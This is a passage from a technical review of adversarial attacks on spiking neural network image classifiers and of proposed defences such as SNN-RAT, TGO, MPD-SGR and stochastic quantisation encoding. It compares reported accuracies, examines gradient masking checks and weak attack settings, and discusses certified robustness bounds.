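The transfer comparison has a different bias. Its adversarial images came from a conventional network with the same design as the conventional target, and attacks may transfer better between networks of the same kind. The spiking network's lead is still some evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show how the network would fare against an attack designed for it.

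### Larger changes, measured differently

Liang and colleagues also concluded that spiking networks are more robust than conventional ones. They trained both kinds with the same layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked each network until it was fooled or the attack reached 25 iterations. Both kinds were fooled nearly every time, but the spiking networks required larger changes to the images. Adversarial images made using the conventional networks fooled the spiking ones less than 12% of the time.

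The conventional networks were attacked with the basic iterative method, while the spiking networks were attacked with Liang and colleagues' own method, which converts gradients into random spike changes. A coarser attack can overshoot the smallest successful change, so the larger perturbations may be due to the attack method rather than the network. The comparison also used an average L2 measure instead of a fixed L-infinity budget.

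The low transfer rate has a similar problem. The basic iterative method, as they describe it, stops as soon as an image fools the network it was made to attack, so the changes are barely large enough to fool that network. The spiking network then received a noisy encoding of those images. Sharmin and colleagues' PGD transfer attacks from conventional networks used a fixed budget of 8/255, and their spiking VGG-5 reached at most 16.0% accuracy under them.

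### Little protection with direct coding

Most recent spiking networks use direct coding, which removes the random encoder. Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021), in *HIRE-SNN*, tested whether any robustness remains. Their networks ran for six to ten time steps, and the attacks used a budget of 8/255 with seven PGD steps of 0.01. The white-box accuracies in percent were:

| Network and data | Type | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
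|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 90.2 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| | Spiking | 87.9 | 35.5 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-12, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 92.6 | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| | Spiking | 91.9 | 21.1 | 0.2 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 69.5 | 16.9 | 8.2 |
| | Spiking | 65.6 | 16.4 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-12, CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 61.5 | 13.5 | 2.8 |
| | Spiking | 61.9 | 10.5 | 0.6 |

Under PGD, the spiking network did worse than its conventional counterpart in three of the four pairs. The exception was VGG-5, where the spiking network's lead shrank from 22 points under FGSM to about three under PGD. The three larger spiking networks also did worse in transfer attacks.

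Unequal attacks are less of a problem for this result, because a better surrogate could only have lowered the spiking networks' scores further. So the result is fairly good evidence that direct coding gives no general protection, at least for networks of this kind.

Kundu and colleagues also checked the proposed causes. Using fewer time steps did not improve their VGG-11's accuracy under attack. The leak reduced a perturbation only within a certain range of leak factors, and the perturbation did not always shrink from one layer to the next.

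Their own defence changes the image during training. It splits the time steps in half, updates the weights after each half, and moves every pixel by one small sign step between the two halves. This adds no training time. It raised the VGG-5's accuracy under PGD from 5.3% to 9.1%, and the CIFAR-10 ResNet-12's from 0.2% to 3.8%. Replacing the sign step with random Gaussian noise gave no noticeable gain.

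### SNN-RAT: limiting how far the weights amplify a change

SNN-RAT, a 2022 defence by Ding and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a penalty on the weights. The penalty limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised a VGG-11's accuracy under seven-step PGD from 0.04% to 21.16%.

Most of that gain seems to come from the adversarial training. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a VGG-11 with the penalty but no adversarial training kept only 0.88% accuracy under PGD. Wang and colleagues found that a WideResNet-16 reached 21.15% with adversarial training alone and 23.90% with the penalty added.

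Even that small gain may disappear when the attack runs for more steps. Liu and colleagues retested both versions with several surrogates and with RGA, and reported the result of the strongest attack. On the WideResNet-16, the penalty raised accuracy from 18.64% to 20.45% under ten PGD steps, but lowered it from 15.17% to 13.12% under fifty. The same reversal occurred on a VGG-11 and on CIFAR-100. However, Wang and colleagues still found a gain of about one point after 40 steps.

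### What sparse gradients can and cannot do

Several newer defences make the input gradient sparse. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) uses sparse regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. According to Luu and Luu's summary of the theory, the gap between a network's vulnerability to attacks and its vulnerability to random noise depends on the number of nonzero gradient entries.

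The linear approximation gives a simple version of this. A sign attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, and random changes of ±ε typically move it by ε‖g‖₂. If k entries of the gradient are nonzero, then

‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ ≤ √k.

An attack can have up to 55 times the effect of noise when all 3,072 entries of the gradient g are nonzero, but at most 17 times when only 300 are. This reduction would protect the network if g described how the loss changes across the budget. In a spiking network, however, the entries that the defence counts come from a surrogate gradient, which may not describe those changes accurately.

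A neuron's margin, its distance from the threshold, shows when a zero is informative. In the earlier example of a first layer with 3 × 3 filters, an attack at 8/255 could shift a potential by at most 0.085 in one time step. Consider a single time step and a surrogate that is zero beyond 0.5 from the threshold:

- A first-layer neuron 0.6 from its threshold gets a zero gradient, and no allowed attack can flip it. The protection is real.
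- A neuron in a later layer, also 0.6 from its threshold, gets a zero gradient too. But if its input weights are 0.1, seven changed spikes in the layer before can shift it by 0.7. The attacker could flip it, but the gradient gives no sign of this.

Moving potentials away from the threshold can prevent an attack from changing whether some neurons spike, while hiding from the attacker other neurons whose spiking the attack could still change.

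In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 VGG-11 trained with sparse regularisation but no adversarial training was 8.55% accurate under seven-step PGD. Liu and colleagues measured 8.08% for a VGG-11 after fifty steps, but 0.25% for a WideResNet-16. The gain seems to hold on VGG-11 but almost vanish on WideResNet-16.

Luu and Luu's undefended SEW-ResNet50 had 40.55% accuracy under PGD, almost 18 points above the best SNN-RAT network, although its clean accuracy was 19 points lower. When an undefended network easily beats adversarially trained ones, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness.

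### Threshold margins and noisy neurons

Wang and colleagues' defence, threshold guarding optimisation (TGO), has two parts. The first adds a penalty of

max(0, m − |u − V_th|)

for each neuron, where m is the desired margin. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises during training, because a strong penalty at the start prevents the network from learning.

The second part adds Gaussian noise to every neuron's potential, with a variance of 0.4 in the experiments. Suppose an attack raises the potential of a neuron from 0.1 below its threshold to the threshold itself. Without noise, the neuron goes from never spiking to always spiking, but with noise, its chance of spiking rises only from 44% to 50%. The noise makes neurons far from the threshold more sensitive to the attack. For a neuron 0.5 below the threshold, the same 0.1 increase has no effect without noise, but with noise it raises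 the chance of spiking from 21% to 26%.

The noise also helps an attacker who knows about it. A noisy neuron's average output is a smooth function of its potential, and the slope of that function is a Gaussian curve with the same width as the noise, as in the derivation of PDSG. An attacker can use this curve as the surrogate gradient and average over several runs.

These are the accuracies in percent that Wang and colleagues report for a WideResNet-16 with four time steps on CIFAR-10, at 8/255:

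| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32 | 14.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TGO | 88.79 | 51.40 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial training | 91.32 | 39.14 | 21.15 | 14.41 | 12.93 |
| Adversarial training with TGO | 88.16 | 63.03 | 42.52 | 24.76 | 20.11 |
| SNN-RAT with TGO | 87.33 | 69.16 | 54.59 | 38.07 | 33.13 |

TGO alone raises accuracy by 37 points under FGSM but by less than half a point under forty PGD steps. With adversarial training, its gain falls from 21 points at seven steps to seven points at forty. Accuracy was still falling at forty steps, so the table doesn't show how low it would go with more.

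An ablation on CIFAR-100 tested the margin penalty and the noise separately. In ordinary training, the penalty alone raised a VGG-11's accuracy under FGSM from 5.9% to 17.1%, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% under forty-step PGD. Adding the penalty to SNN-RAT lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%, while adding only the noise raised it to 9.1%. This suggests that the margin penalty helps mostly against one-step attacks.

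Wang and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on CIFAR-100 and averaged each gradient over three runs to reduce noise. At seven steps, TGO with adversarial training had 18.93% accuracy and sparse regularisation had 14.48%. At forty steps, these fell to 7.53% and 7.20%.

Liu and colleagues measured lower accuracy when they retested TGO. Without adversarial training, their TGO version of the WideResNet-16 had 0.18% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 6.14% in the original work. Under fifty steps, its accuracy was 0.00%. Their network ran for eight time steps instead of four, which may explain part of the difference. But they also searched over surrogate gradients, and a defence that works by keeping membrane potentials away from the threshold should be especially sensitive to the choice of surrogate.

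### MPD-SGR: fewer potentials inside the surrogate's window

Jiang and colleagues' method penalises the share of potentials that fall where the surrogate is nonzero. They treat each channel's distances from the threshold as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a triangle of half-width γ, the share is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With γ = 1, μ = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, about 84% of potentials are inside the window. Moving the mean to −1.5 and doubling the spread reduces this to 30%. Training with the penalty did change the potentials in this way, lowering their mean and widening their spread.

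For a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 with eight time steps, the method raised accuracy under seven-step PGD from 0.88% to 20.55% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. When combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack from 22.95% to 33.38%. The gain was smaller for a WideResNet-16 without adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 0.02% to 8.44%.

The main attack used the same triangular surrogate whose window the defence had emptied, so part of the gain may come from depriving that attack of useful gradients. The defended networks also did much better than undefended ones against BPTR, which has no window, but BPTR is often the weaker estimator. When the team tried three other surrogates, the networks' clean accuracies changed too, which suggests that they retrained each network with the surrogate being tested. A better test would attack one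 fixed, trained network with wider surrogates, such as the arctangent.

Some of the gain is probably real, because the MPD-SGR network also lost less accuracy under random noise, which uses no gradients. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.42% to 64.21%, while a network with only the SNN-RAT weight penalty fell from 72.82% to 49.86%. This shows that the MPD-SGR network is less sensitive to typical changes, but not how accurate it is under the worst change within the budget.

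### Stochastic quantisation encoding

Liu and colleagues' own defence, published in October 2026, adds controlled randomness to the input. It multiplies each pixel value x by a whole number N, rounds the result up or down at random, and divides by N. The chance of rounding up equals the fractional part of N·x, so the average stays at x. With N = 2, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1.0 with probability 40% and 0.5 with probability 60%.

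With N = 1, this is Poisson coding. As N grows, it approaches direct coding, because the variance at each time step is at most 1/(4N²). The table gives accuracies in percent for an undefended CIFAR-10 VGG-11 with eight time steps:

| Encoding | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stochastic quantisation, N = 2 | 87.36 | 6.36 | 16.82 |
| Poisson | 81.67 | 14.66 | 29.11 |

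The encoding, combined with SNN-RAT on a WideResNet-16, raised accuracy under fifty-step PGD from 13.12% to 26.63%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.14% to 88.91%.

The gain almost disappears at N = 8. Averaged over eight time steps, the encoding noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.088 at N = 2, which is above the attack budget of 0.031, and up to 0.022 at N = 8, which is below it. Noise larger than the budget may obscure the perturbation, which would be real protection. It may also obscure the gradient the attacker uses. Averaging over encodings could partly recover that gradient, but the main description of the attacks does not mention doing so.

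The Auto-PGD results suggest that the noise interfered with the attack. With direct coding, Auto-PGD was about as strong as ten-step PGD or stronger on all the adversarially trained networks. With stochastic quantisation it was much weaker, leaving the SNN-RAT network with 48.43% accuracy compared with 33.71% under PGD. Auto-PGD relies on comparing losses between steps, and with a random encoder a high loss may be due to chance.

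### The attack settings compared

All the studies in this table except Liang and colleagues' used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for their main tests:

| Study | Input | Time steps | Steps in the main iterated attacks | Gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharmin and colleagues | Poisson | 100 or 200 | 7 | Surrogate |
| Liang and colleagues | Random spikes | 15 | Up to 25 | Surrogate, converted to spike changes |
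| Kundu and colleagues | Direct | 6 to 10 | 7 | Surrogate |
| SNN-RAT | Direct | 8 | 7 | Surrogate, BPTR and conventional twin |
| Wang and colleagues | Direct | 4 | 7 to 40 | Surrogate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mostly direct | 2 to 8 | 7 | Surrogate and BPTR |
| Liu and colleagues | Direct, quantised and Poisson | 8 | 10 to 50 | Several surrogates and RGA |

Since 2020, PGD attacks on spiking networks have usually used seven steps. That is too few, because the rankings of SNN-RAT and TGO both changed when the number of steps rose from about ten to forty or fifty. Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Wang and colleagues' TGO network has 71.38% accuracy under an attack they call RFGSM and 51.40% under FGSM, so their RFGSM is weaker than FGSM, while Liu and colleagues' RFGSM is nearly as strong as ten-step PGD.

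### Checks for gradient masking

Kundu and colleagues applied five checks from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Jiang and colleagues repeated them. Both teams reported that their networks passed all five. The examples are for a VGG-5 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10:

| Sign of a sound attack | HIRE-SNN | MPD-SGR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD beats FGSM | Yes, 9.1% accuracy against 38.0% | Yes, 20.55% against 47.59% |
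| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks | Yes, 9.1% against 14.9% under PGD | Yes |
| A larger ε lowers accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| A very large ε lowers accuracy to zero | Yes, about 0% | Falls to random guessing, 10% |
| Random search finds nothing that gradients miss | No search reported | No search reported |

Two of these passes are doubtful. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. A fall to only 10% suggests that the attack scrambled the image without reliably making the network answer wrongly. The fifth check is whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, which requires running the search. Kundu and colleagues instead argued that FGSM and PGD sometimes fool the network, and Jiang and colleagues adopted the same argument.

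More iterations should also strengthen the attack at first and then stop helping. Kundu and colleagues found that accuracy nearly levelled off after about 40 steps. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, but an attack can also level off because its gradients lead to a poor local maximum of the loss.

The main weakness of these checks for spiking networks is that the first four mostly compare an attack with weaker versions of itself. If the surrogate gives the right sign for many pixels and the wrong sign for the rest, PGD will still beat FGSM and a larger ε will still help, even though a better surrogate would lower accuracy far more. Wang and colleagues' TGO network passes the first check, with accuracy falling steadily from FGSM to forty-step PGD, but Liu and colleagues' retest found much lower accuracy at ten steps.

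The transfer check has the same weakness when the substitute is also a spiking network, since both attacks then use similar surrogate gradients. Using a conventional substitute as well may help, because in Sharmin and colleagues' experiments, images made on a conventional network lowered the spiking network's accuracy more than images made on another spiking network.

### What a weak inner attack does to training

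Adversarial training computes its loss on the images that the inner attack finds, so this loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It can fall because the network has become more robust or because the inner attack has become worse at finding adversarial examples.

Wang and colleagues' and Jiang and colleagues' comparisons used adversarial training with only two PGD steps at a budget of 2/255, but tested the networks at 8/255. Training at the smaller budget keeps clean accuracy high but doesn't cover most of the perturbations allowed in the test. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet-16 had an accuracy of 91.32% on clean images and 14.41% under twenty-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' conventional network, trained with seven steps at 8/255, had 87.3% and 45.8%. The designs also differ, so this gap doesn't show that spiking networks gain less robustness from adversarial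 training.

Adversarial training at the full budget doesn't remove the problem if the surrogate gradient is poor. The attack used in training misses adversarial examples in the same places at every update, so the loss never trains the network to resist them. The parallel spiking network in the ASSG tests is the clearest example.

A weak baseline also makes new defences look better than they are. When adversarial training alone gives about 13% robust accuracy, a method that adds noise or hides gradients can easily appear to double it. A fairer comparison would train the baseline at the test budget with a stronger inner attack. But every extra PGD step slows training, which is probably why many teams use so few.

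### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the prediction, so it doesn't depend on any attack or surrogate. One way to get one is to compute the lowest and highest possible values of every neuron's potential, layer by layer. A neuron whose whole range lies below the threshold cannot spike for any input within the budget.

Suppose an attack can change the input to the example neuron, which has a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, by up to 0.085. If the clean input is 0.3, the attacked input is at most 0.385 and the potential never exceeds 0.77, so the neuron is certified silent. If the clean input is 0.6, constant inputs between 0.515 and 0.685 produce anywhere from zero to two spikes in four steps. The bounds for the next layer must cover all of these spike counts, so the ranges widen with depth. Certified training adjusts the weights to keep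 the ranges narrow, and *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) adapted it to spiking networks.

Random encoding allows another kind of certificate, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (2024). A simple version follows from the encoder itself. Changing a pixel's brightness by δ_i changes its chance of spiking at each step by the same amount, so over T steps the probability of any prediction can change by at most

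T·(|δ_1| + |δ_2| + … + |δ_n|).

If a network with four time steps gives the correct class 90% of the time, this bound keeps it above 50% as long as the absolute changes add up to less than 0.1. An attack at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can make changes that add up to 96, nearly a thousand times more. This version of the guarantee is therefore valid but not useful for the usual L-infinity budget.

Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues each give an upper bound on the damage an attack can do, but neither bound is a certificate. Both treat the network as linear for each fixed pattern of spikes, and bound the damage by the steepest slope among the patterns within reach. This works for a continuous function, such as a ReLU network, but a spiking network's output jumps when the pattern changes. With direct coding and a fixed pattern of spikes, the later layers receive the same input whatever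 the pixel values are, so every slope is zero. The bound would then be zero too, even though an attack that changes the pattern can change the output.
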